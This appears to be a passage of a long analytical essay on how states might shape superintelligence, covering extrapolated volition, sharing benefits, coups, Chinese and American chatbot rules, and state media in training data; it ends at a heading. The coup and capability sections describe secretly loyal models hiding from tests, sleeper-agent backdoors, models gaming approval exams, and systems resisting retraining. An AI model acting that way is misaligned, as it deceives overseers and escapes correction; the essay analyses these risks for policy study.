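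Yudkowsky argues that the design of a superintelligence should not give people a reason to fight over it. He imagines members of al-Qaeda who are about to program one and sincerely fear getting it wrong. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew in the same position. The American would never agree to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that both sides could accept. They might tell him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and include everyone in the world. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice. Under this rule, nobody may put his own name into the recommendation, because a man who thinks he should own the world can't expect others to accept that as a general principle.

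This matters for a national project because of the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe. China would have much less reason to attack an American data centre if the system inside gave Chinese citizens the same weight as Americans. But China would have to believe that promise, which is hard when the system is secret. Yudkowsky limits his argument to projects whose builders fear their own mistakes and want to avoid a fight, and says he doesn't know whether even those would agree. That excludes a government that wants an advantage over its rivals. It also excludes one that depends on its citizens' ignorance, since the procedure begins by asking what they would want if they knew more.

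### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

The procedure extrapolates the wishes only of humans alive when it starts. Animals, future generations and conscious machines would count only if those humans turned out to care about them. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom instead suggests that many other sentient creatures should also get a significant share of the benefits. Yudkowsky prefers to let humanity decide whether to include other beings, because a programmer who decided in advance would be making a moral choice for everyone.

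A system that followed humanity's collective wishes would leave minorities unprotected. Yudkowsky considers what would happen if only 20% of people cared about fairness. The selfish 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or might exclude the other 20%. He admits this could happen but refuses to add a bill of rights, because that would put the programmers' judgement above humanity's. His main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", who would review the result before the system acted and could only approve or reject it.

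He also allows the programmers to switch off a system they dislike and try another definition of what people want, but perhaps only three times. This limit would be especially important for a state, because a ministry that could try fifty plausible definitions and keep its favourite could choose the outcome while claiming to have consulted the world.

People's wishes may also never converge. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the proposal's two main problems, along with the enormous difficulty of building it. Yudkowsky expects a fair amount of agreement because he thinks many disputes rest on factual mistakes and hostile wishes tend to cancel out. Each group's wish to harm another meets that group's resistance, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives an easy example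 of agreement, which is that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips.

Agreement on avoiding disaster would not settle questions such as how to divide wealth or whether to create billions of digital minds. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely, even under fairly good conditions, that most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If they are right, coherent extrapolated volition might prevent catastrophes but do little else. That would still be a very good result, and close to the "emergency first aid" that Yudkowsky expected from it.

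Politicians could abuse the idea of extrapolated volition long before anyone could build a system based on it. A government could ignore what its citizens say and claim to know what they would want if they were wiser. Yudkowsky argues that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests, because people are too bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and enjoy interfering too much.

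### The common good principle

Bostrom proposed a simpler standard, the "common good principle", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to the book, the principle is that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The principle includes no procedure for finding out what people want, so a state could adopt it without solving any of the problems with extrapolation. It is also so vague that almost any government could claim to follow it.

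Bostrom wanted people to agree early on the principle that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared. Nobody yet knows who will build the first one, so nobody knows who would lose by promising to share. A contributor quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, says the principle itself matters less than spreading the expectation before anyone has a "very strong, selfish interest in flouting it".

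*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) adds an argument from fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a superintelligence project, so she deserves some of the benefit if it succeeds.

They also argue that sharing would be very cheap. A poor state that gives away 0.1% of its income makes little difference to the world, but a state made rich enough by superintelligence could give everyone on Earth an excellent life by giving away the same percentage. The most important thing is that it gives something. They calculate that 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings.

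Logarithmic utility assumes that every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, so an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. Under this assumption, if superintelligence raised the winning state's yearly income from $30 trillion to $30,000 trillion, the state would lose little satisfaction by giving 1% of the new total to the 8 billion people who live elsewhere.

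| | Income before | Income after | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, giving nothing | $30 trillion | $30,000 trillion | ln 1,000 = 6.91 |
| Winner, giving 1% | $30 trillion | $29,700 trillion | ln 990 = 6.90 |
| A foreigner on $5,000 a year | $5,000 | $42,500 | ln 8.5 = 2.14 |

The gift costs the winner 0.01 and gives each of these foreigners more than 2. (The units are only comparable if a state's satisfaction works like a person's, which is a big simplification.)

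Before the race is over, it is in each state's own interest to agree to share the prize. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 1,000 units, the loser keeps the single unit it already has, and each state's utility is the logarithm of what it ends up with. Without an agreement, each has an expected utility of half of ln 1,000, or 3.45. If both promise that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the prize, each one's expected utility rises to the average of ln 900 and ln 101, or 5.71. Bostrom and his co-authors point out that the promise works like insurance.

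After the race, the winner can gain 0.11 in utility by breaking its promise. Under logarithmic utility, a rich winner loses little by giving, but it never gains. It will therefore give only if it cares at least slightly about foreigners or cannot back out. If it gave their combined utility one hundredth of the weight of its own, it would choose to give away about 1% of its income. If it gave their utility no weight, it would give nothing, however rich it became.

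The argument fails more seriously if the state values its lead. Suppose its main rival has an income of $30 trillion and 1.4 billion of the 8 billion people who receive the gift. The rival's share of the $300 trillion is $52.5 trillion, which raises its income to $82.5 trillion. The gift reduces the ratio of the winner's income to the rival's from 1,000 to 360. If the winner measures success by the logarithm of that ratio, its utility falls from 6.91 to 5.89, a loss about 100 times as large as when it did not value its lead.

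Bostrom and colleagues apply their claim only to aims that have some support, meet no direct opposition and compete with other aims only for resources. This excludes a state that wants to stay far ahead of a rival, because that aim directly opposes the rival's prosperity. The state could exclude the rival's citizens from what it shares, but then it would no longer be sharing with all of humanity. It could give them medicine instead of money, but the rival could then spend less on hospitals and more on weapons.

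The diminishing value of wealth is also uncertain. *Superintelligence 28* notes that resources might keep their value better in future if they could buy extra years of life, and a ruler who hoped to live for a thousand years might find 1% much harder to give up.

### Leaders and the people they need

Leaders make a state's decisions, so the state doesn't really have a utility function of its own. Those leaders want to stay in office, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists, builds a general theory on this assumption. The "selectorate" is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders reward that coalition, and its size determines the cheapest way to do so.

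Suppose the leader of a country of 20 million people has $10 billion to spend. The leader could use it for clean water and hospitals worth $1,500 to each resident, or give it to supporters in cash.

| | Small coalition | Large coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters the leader needs | 1,000 officers and officials | 8 million voters |
| Cash for each supporter | $10 million | $1,250 |
| Value of public services to each | $1,500 | $1,500 |
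| Better way to keep their support | Cash | Public services |

Public services become the better choice once the leader needs more than about 6.7 million supporters. The leader in the right-hand column may be no kinder than the other leader, but cannot afford to bribe so many people.

The leader with a small coalition may not have to pay each insider the full $10 million. If the 1,000 insiders come from a ruling party of a million members, an insider who helps overthrow the leader has no guarantee of a place in the next coalition. If the new leader chose its members at random, the insider's chance would be one in a thousand. Insiders therefore stay loyal for much less than $10 million, and the leader keeps the rest.

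Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a leader who answers to 8 million voters would want a superintelligent system to produce things like cheap energy and medical treatment. A leader who answers to 1,000 insiders would want it to make those insiders rich and monitor everyone else, though both leaders might describe their projects as serving the nation.

AI could also shrink the coalition a leader needs. Bostrom and colleagues, citing Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, warn that automated surveillance and security could allow a regime to survive without support from the public or wider elites. If machines did the work of the police and the army, the leader might need only 20 people instead of 1,000. A comment in the Future of Life Institute's *Shared Benefit Principle* (2018) points out that AI could help to extend life, and so remove one of the most powerful causes of political change, the death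 of a dictator.

Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the statistical evidence for selectorate theory in 2008 and found that most of the results they tested did not hold once they properly controlled for democracy. Public services may therefore improve because of elections, free speech and legal rights rather than the size of the coalition. Leaders also act on their beliefs, and some autocrats with small coalitions have built good schools and hospitals. The theory is better at explaining what leaders can do and still keep power than at predicting what each of them will do.

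### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments depend on ordinary people for more than votes. People pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army, and they can strike or refuse to obey. Two works published in 2025 argue that AI could end this dependence.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares advanced AI to oil. Economists have long noticed that many oil-rich countries govern their people badly, and one common explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most jobs to have the same effect in many more countries.

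Education shows how the incentive could change. Suppose a state spends $10,000 to train a worker, who then earns more and pays an extra $25,000 in tax over a lifetime. The state makes $15,000, so even a selfish government would pay for the training. If AI takes most of the work and the extra tax falls to $2,000, the state loses $8,000. It may still pay for the training because voters demand it or ministers believe in education, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so.

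*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI replaces workers, artists and officials, these institutions could drift away from human interests without anyone planning it. The changes would also reinforce each other. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have a reason to favour them in law, and those companies could spend some of their profits persuading the public that the laws are good.

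This can happen even if every AI system obeys its owner. A ministry might replace a thousand clerks because the software is cheaper, and a company might replace its staff because its competitors have. Each decision is reasonable, but together they leave most people with nothing to offer that the state or the market needs.

Retired people are the best counterexample to both arguments. Most of them do no paid work and many pay little tax, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Pensioners vote, younger people expect to grow old, and many people think the old deserve support. Norway is a similar counterexample involving oil. It was already a stable democracy when it found large reserves in 1969, and it has shared the wealth widely.

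Working people had bargaining power when they won the institutions that now protect pensioners. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote largely because they feared revolution. Established institutions might survive once that fear is gone, as Norway's survived its oil wealth. A country without them would find it much harder to build them once its rulers no longer need its people.

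The outcome also depends on how completely AI replaces human workers. If AI does 90% of the work but the remaining 10% is essential, the people who do it could still bring the country to a halt. They might even have more leverage than workers do now, because a smaller group would be easier to organise.

### Coups and secret loyalties

Institutions can also fall suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, argue that AI could remove the main obstacle to seizing a state, the need for many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, as an army of machines might have done, and the coup collapsed within three days.

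Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group to take power.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, perhaps while presenting this as a way to save money. Nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone who helps to build the systems could train them to serve a hidden master. They would behave normally in every test and act for that person only when the chance came.
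- **Exclusive access.** The heads of a company or a government project could use a far better model than anyone else has, and ask it to plan a takeover or find weaknesses in the country's defences.

A government-run project would increase some of these dangers and reduce others. It would put the strongest system close to the army and the intelligence services, and secrecy would make exclusive access easier to arrange. But a company executive would find it harder to insert a hidden loyalty if security officials were checking the work, though those officials would need oversight too.

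Recursive self-improvement makes secret loyalty much more dangerous. If a model with a secret loyalty helps to design its successor, it can pass the loyalty on, and each generation can hide it better. One engineer could then control every later system by making a single change to an early one, even long after the people who might have noticed the change have stopped reading the code.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models can be trained to hide behaviour of this kind. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and in some cases it taught the model to conceal it better. Responding to a date is far simpler than being loyal to a person, which requires a model to judge when an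 action would help that person. The experiment makes secret loyalties plausible, but it does not show that anyone could build a useful one.

Inspection may also work better than these results suggest. In another Anthropic experiment, in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found it, while the team that could only talk to the model did not. An outside inspector of a state project would probably need the same access, which a secret programme would be reluctant to give.

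### Elections, courts and a free press

One objection is that democracies already have ways to stop leaders from using public property for themselves. Voters can remove a government that builds a system to serve its friends. Courts can block illegal orders even in wartime, as the US Supreme Court did in 1952 when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. Journalists can expose what officials hide. In selectorate theory's terms, these institutions keep the winning coalition large, which gives a democratic leader a selfish reason to share the benefits.

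This is a strong reply to the claim that any state would build AI for a narrow elite. It also helps explain why the same system could be much more dangerous under one government than another. But the institutions need information and time, and a fast, secret project could deprive them of both.

Exposing and ending a secret government programme can be slow. The US government had collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents about it to journalists in 2013. Congress ended the programme two years later. The press's success depended on an insider who was willing to break the law. A laboratory that does most of its work with AI agents would have fewer potential whistleblowers, unless its builders designed the agents to report crimes to someone outside.

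Elections face a further problem if AI becomes very good at persuasion. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost any position. A government with the only such system could win an honest vote count by changing what people wanted. They suggest that people might need their own AI advisers before their consent meant much. Competing parties with similar systems would also provide some protection, which is an argument against letting only the government have the best models.

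Courts depend on people to carry out their rulings. A judge can order a ministry to switch off an illegal system, but an official has to obey and a technician has to do the work. If the system takes instructions only from the ministry, the ruling takes effect only if the ministry accepts it. Today an official who defies a court has to worry that subordinates will refuse to help. An AI that did the subordinates' work would remove that worry unless its specification put the law above the minister.

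Foreigners get much less from any of these protections. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and nobody else can vote in an American election. Even a perfectly democratic United States could build a system that served its own citizens honestly and left everyone else to rely on American generosity. American voters might well insist on sharing the benefits, but they could also decide that staying ahead of China mattered more.

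## Government rules on what AI models may say

China and the United States both have official rules on the political content of AI models. China's rules apply to chatbots and similar services for the public, and companies must test their models before release. The American rules apply only to models that the federal government buys. A state's interests can enter a system through training data, specifications and approval tests, and the two countries use these in very different ways. Governments also influence models without rules, through the news and official texts in their training data.

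### China's test for "core socialist values"

Article 4 of China's 2023 measures on generative AI requires services to uphold the Communist Party's twelve "core socialist values", which include prosperity, democracy, patriotism and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services completed the required registration in 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China also audits companies' models. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive material.

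Words like "harmony" are too vague to test a chatbot's answers against, so developers use a more exact national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but according to its introduction it supports the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft it.

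The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight come under socialist values and range from subversion and separatism to pornography and "false and harmful information". Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy, theft of trade secrets and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Much of the list would be familiar to European regulators. The standard then sets these minimum tests.

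| What the developer tests | Material | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Everything from that source | Random | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | All data of one type, such as text | 4,000 items by hand, 10% by software | 96% clean by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | At least 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% free of the listed risks |
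| Questions it should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | At least 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Developers must update the question banks every month. They also keep a library of at least 10,000 filter keywords and update it every week, so they can start filtering a newly sensitive name within days.

The last two tests work against each other. A company could pass the first with a model that refuses every question about China, but the second must include questions the model should answer about China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs". For example, the model has to explain how the national legislature works but refuse to write a leaflet calling for Tibetan independence. Its explanation must also avoid harming the national image, or it could count against the model in the content test. The developer therefore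 has to teach the model an acceptable account of Chinese politics.

A model can pass the content test despite many wrong answers on socialist values, because the 90% pass mark covers all 31 risks together. If a developer writes 2,000 questions and includes the minimum of 400 on the eight risks under socialist values, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model could get half of those wrong and everything else right, and still pass. The refusal test is stricter, because all its required topics come from the political and discrimination lists and a sample of 300 allows only 15 failures.

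Developers also write their own test questions, so they could get a good score by writing easy ones. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies are competing so fiercely. But the regulator can run its own audits and can fine companies or shut them down.

### The American order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. In it, he objects that one model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and that another refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

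- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

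The first principle is hard to object to, but the second is less neutral than its name suggests, because the only dogma the order identifies is one held by the president's opponents. The order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. A model that explained the research on unconscious bias might therefore satisfy the first principle and still get its vendor into trouble under the second.

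The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies' spending and procurement, published the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025. It gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. A vendor normally has to supply:

1. a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
2. a model card or similar document, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it performs badly;
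3. instructions for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation). The order tells officials to avoid demanding the model's weights where possible.

Suppose the Department of Agriculture buys a chatbot for farmers, and users report that it keeps adding political opinions to its answers about subsidies. The department can tell the vendor to fix it. If the vendor doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the department can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. There is no national set of test questions or passing score, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

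| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| Main evidence | Test scores and records of training data | Documents about the model |
| Possible penalty | No release, a fine or closure | Loss of the contract and the cost of removal |

The Chinese rules are much more intrusive than the American order. An American company can ignore the order and sell the same chatbot to everyone except the government, and the US Constitution would make it very hard for Congress to impose the Chinese test on private speech. The order could still affect ordinary users, because a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust the model everyone uses than to train a separate one for the government.

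The disclosure option is the best part of the American approach. A vendor can comply with the rule on partisan judgements partly by publishing its instructions to the model, so outsiders can see what the vendor has done. But the order lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems, which the public would be least able to check. The order also covers only what a model says. The Pentagon and Anthropic have had a separate dispute over what the armed forces may do with a model.

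### Portraits of 3,991 people

Models from different countries have different political leanings. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. It used a two-step method rather than asking the models for their opinions, because answers to political questionnaires change with small changes in wording.

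The researchers first asked a model to describe a politically relevant person, such as Edward Snowden, using a prompt that didn't mention politics or bias. Then they gave the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate how favourable the description was, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this for 3,991 people in up to six languages, and checked the descriptions against Wikipedia to make sure they were about the right person.

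American models writing in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models writing in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with a few exceptions. Western models as a group favoured people associated with equality, minority rights and peace. The outliers included Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values.

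Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured progressive figures more than the other American models did, while xAI's Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to China and Russia. Since Alibaba and Baidu work under the same regulations, the state evidently leaves companies some choice over their models' political leanings.

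The experiment does not fully support the paper's title. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences, and they acknowledge that a model trained largely on Russian text might lean towards Russian views whatever its makers believed. They collected the answers in November and December 2024, before the American order and the current Chinese standard, so the results can't show the effect of either.

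They are wary of laws that require neutrality. In their view, there is no neutral position from which to measure bias, and a government can easily use a neutrality requirement to promote its own opinions. They would rather prevent a few models from dominating the market and make developers disclose the choices that shape a model's politics. Their criticism applies to the second principle of the American order, though the order's disclosure option is close to what they recommend.

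### Instructions to Chinese models

A developer can give a model a political slant deliberately, by training or programming it to avoid certain answers, but a slant can also come from the training data without anyone intending it. Refusals in stock phrases suggest deliberate instruction, especially if they appear in every language. A fluent opinion that changes with the language of the question looks more like an effect of the training data. Neither sign is conclusive, because a developer can instruct a model in only one language.

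Pan and Xu looked for signs of government instruction in Chinese models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. They put each question to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

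Some of the Chinese models' answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Baichuan and ChatGLM were within the American range, at about 8%.

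Training data alone could have produced a gap like this, since decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tested that explanation with three comparisons.

1. **Language.** If the gap came from censored Chinese text, it should have shrunk a great deal in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.
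2. **Sensitivity.** If Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious, they should have done badly on harmless questions too. On 30 less sensitive topics the gap was much smaller.
3. **Timing.** ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least.

The first two comparisons are good evidence that companies deliberately restrict their models. The third is weak because it depends on one model, whose university developers may have had different priorities. Pan and Xu call the study observational, and it can't prove that the regulations caused the refusals. The wide range among the Chinese models, from 10% to 60%, suggests that companies interpret their duties very differently.

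In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. NIST (2025) published the first results that September. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models did. The American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

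The absolute rates were lower than readers might expect from this ratio. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. iHLS, a technology news site, says the test had 190 questions and describes DeepSeek's answers as "consistently" reflecting the party line. If V3.1 answered each question once, 12% would be about 23 answers, too few to call consistent.

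V3.1's higher figure in Chinese might come from its training data. DeepSeek might also have focused its political training on Chinese, since most of the users the Chinese regulator cares about write in Chinese. CAISI later also scored Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for alignment with the Communist Party and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5 and an Alibaba model.

CAISI's 2026 reports mainly cover subjects other than political narratives. One compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. The stated scope of another, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, is capabilities, security and safeguards. The narrative tests are useful but limited, because a government that tests only for a rival's propaganda will not detect its own.

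### State media in the training data

American models provide the clearest evidence of absorbed bias, since OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to train their models to praise Beijing, let alone mainly in Chinese. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) traces the influence of Chinese state media through six studies.

Researchers compared the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training models, with articles that the Chinese state had written or coordinated, looking for matching runs of five words. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. That was 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

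A company might filter state media out of its training data, and commercial developers rarely publish that data. Waight and colleagues therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed ordinary web text. This is fairly good evidence that the models were trained on the articles or copies of them.

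In the third study, researchers tested cause and effect by continuing to train Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect. In one example from *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same team, the original model called China an autocratic country, while the retrained model called it a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

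The team warns that models give extra weight to text they have seen recently, so the experiment probably exaggerates the influence of the same articles in ordinary training. The experiment is still the strongest part of the research because only the added documents changed.

Waight and colleagues then tested commercial models with their own questions and with questions from real users. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The pattern also appeared for Russia and North Korea.

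The last study covered 37 countries in which one language is dominant. Models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English where the press was less free, but there was little difference where it was very free. This is only a correlation. Models are also worse at some of these languages, and a model that writes poor Turkmen may give blander answers about every government. But the results for China make the study's explanation plausible, and its repeat of the test with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries showed the same pattern.

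The researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models. Officials wanted to control what their own citizens read, and the models were trained on the resulting text. Now that the research is public, governments have a reason to influence models deliberately, by publishing large amounts of favourable text for developers to collect.

Small languages would be the easiest targets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. It found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, the language of a minority that the Chinese government has heavily repressed. There are few other Uyghur sources online for a model to learn from. The paper also found that Russia's English-language state outlets cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's mostly cover Ukraine, so a model's training data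 is likely to include Russian state reporting on many subjects unrelated to the war.

Developers can filter such material, but this requires political choices too. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, describes how the model's Latvian developers removed Russian state propaganda from its training data, partly by using a list of banned websites from Latvia's media regulator. They also filtered Russian text by topic, because Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as gay rights, and the text that remains online gives a false picture of public opinion. This is a reasonable response to censorship, but it also means that one government's decision helped determine how much of another government's news went into the model's training data.

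### America.gov

The US government had to apply its own principles when it launched a chatbot, America.gov. Trump presented it on 29 September 2026 as "one front door for every single question" people might have for the federal government. OMB, which wrote the guidance on neutral AI, runs it with the General Services Administration.

On the first day the chatbot contradicted the president on several subjects. Cameron, in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*, reports that it gave these answers, among others:

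- Americans, not foreign companies, pay for Trump's import tariffs.
- American elections are generally secure, and proven voter fraud is tiny compared with the number of votes.
- Consumer prices are not going down.
- Trump's main domestic policy law of 2025 is likely to add trillions of dollars to the national debt and cost more than ten million people their health insurance.

Democratic politicians quickly shared the answers. The chatbot had taken most of them from official publications, such as estimates by the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, not the president. Answers based on the records of many government offices will sometimes contradict the president. They can also reflect his decisions, as when the chatbot referred to the "Gulf of America (formerly the Gulf of Mexico)" because Trump had changed the official name. Officials can therefore change some of the chatbot's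 answers by changing the documents, without changing the model.

A day later some of the answers had changed, according to *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, a report by the news agency AFP published by NDTV. When asked on Tuesday about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, the chatbot replied that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the outcome. On Wednesday it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." It still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under President Biden was the worst ever.

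Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) cites CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale's view that the administration had changed the chatbot, but the article says only that the administration "appears" to have done so. AFP could not establish whether officials had altered the settings. A White House official told AFP that the site would continue to be updated with accurate information, but did not elaborate.

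Someone probably changed the chatbot's instructions. Language models vary their wording between conversations, but a sudden switch from a sourced answer to a general rule about elections looks like the result of a new line in the system prompt or a new filter. The motive is less certain. The chatbot had already avoided some political questions on its first day, and the site's guidance excluded campaign and party information. A nervous official might have extended that rule after seeing the headlines, without any order from the White House. If the aim was to protect the president from every contradiction, the change failed, because the answer about inflation remained.

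The new answer appears to favour nobody, so it might satisfy the principle of neutrality. It does badly on truth-seeking, because whether officials found widespread fraud in 2020 is a factual question with a well-documented answer. If the government published the system prompt with dated changes, as its order encourages vendors to do, anyone could see what had changed and when, and perhaps who was right about the motive.

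### Why a more capable system could behave differently

Existing models clearly reflect states' rules and information policies, but nearly all the evidence is about how they answer questions. A far more capable system would also act, perhaps by running a ministry's computers or designing other AI systems. How a model answers questions about Liu Xiaobo may not predict whether it would help the police find his supporters, and none of the experiments tested this.

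Political training is also fairly easy to undo at present. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and published the result. R1 did not resist the retraining, but Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent system would protect its goals concerns systems that plan ahead and understand what retraining would do to them. If he is right, the ease of correcting a chatbot in 2025 is very weak evidence that its distant successors could be corrected.

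Waight and colleagues found that the difference between Chinese and English answers grew with the size of the model. The evidence so far therefore gives little support to the hope that smarter models will recognise propaganda by comparing sources and noticing what censors left out. But even the largest models in the study answered quickly from what they had learned in training. A system that spent a week investigating a question might reach a better answer, though it might also infer which answer its owners wanted.

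That would make exams like China's less reliable. A capable model could recognise the 300 questions as a test, give the approved answers and behave differently afterwards. The Chinese standard tells developers to look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and suggests further training as one way to remove them. In Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments, further safety training often left the hidden behaviour in place.

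These rules might not apply to a superintelligent system built by a government. China's measures exempt models that a developer keeps for its own use, and the American order allows exceptions for national security. A secret government project in either country would probably be exempt, so the officials in charge could choose the system's values without meeting even the standards their government sets for public chatbots.

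## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In early 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Two federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws.

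### The contract and the ultimatum

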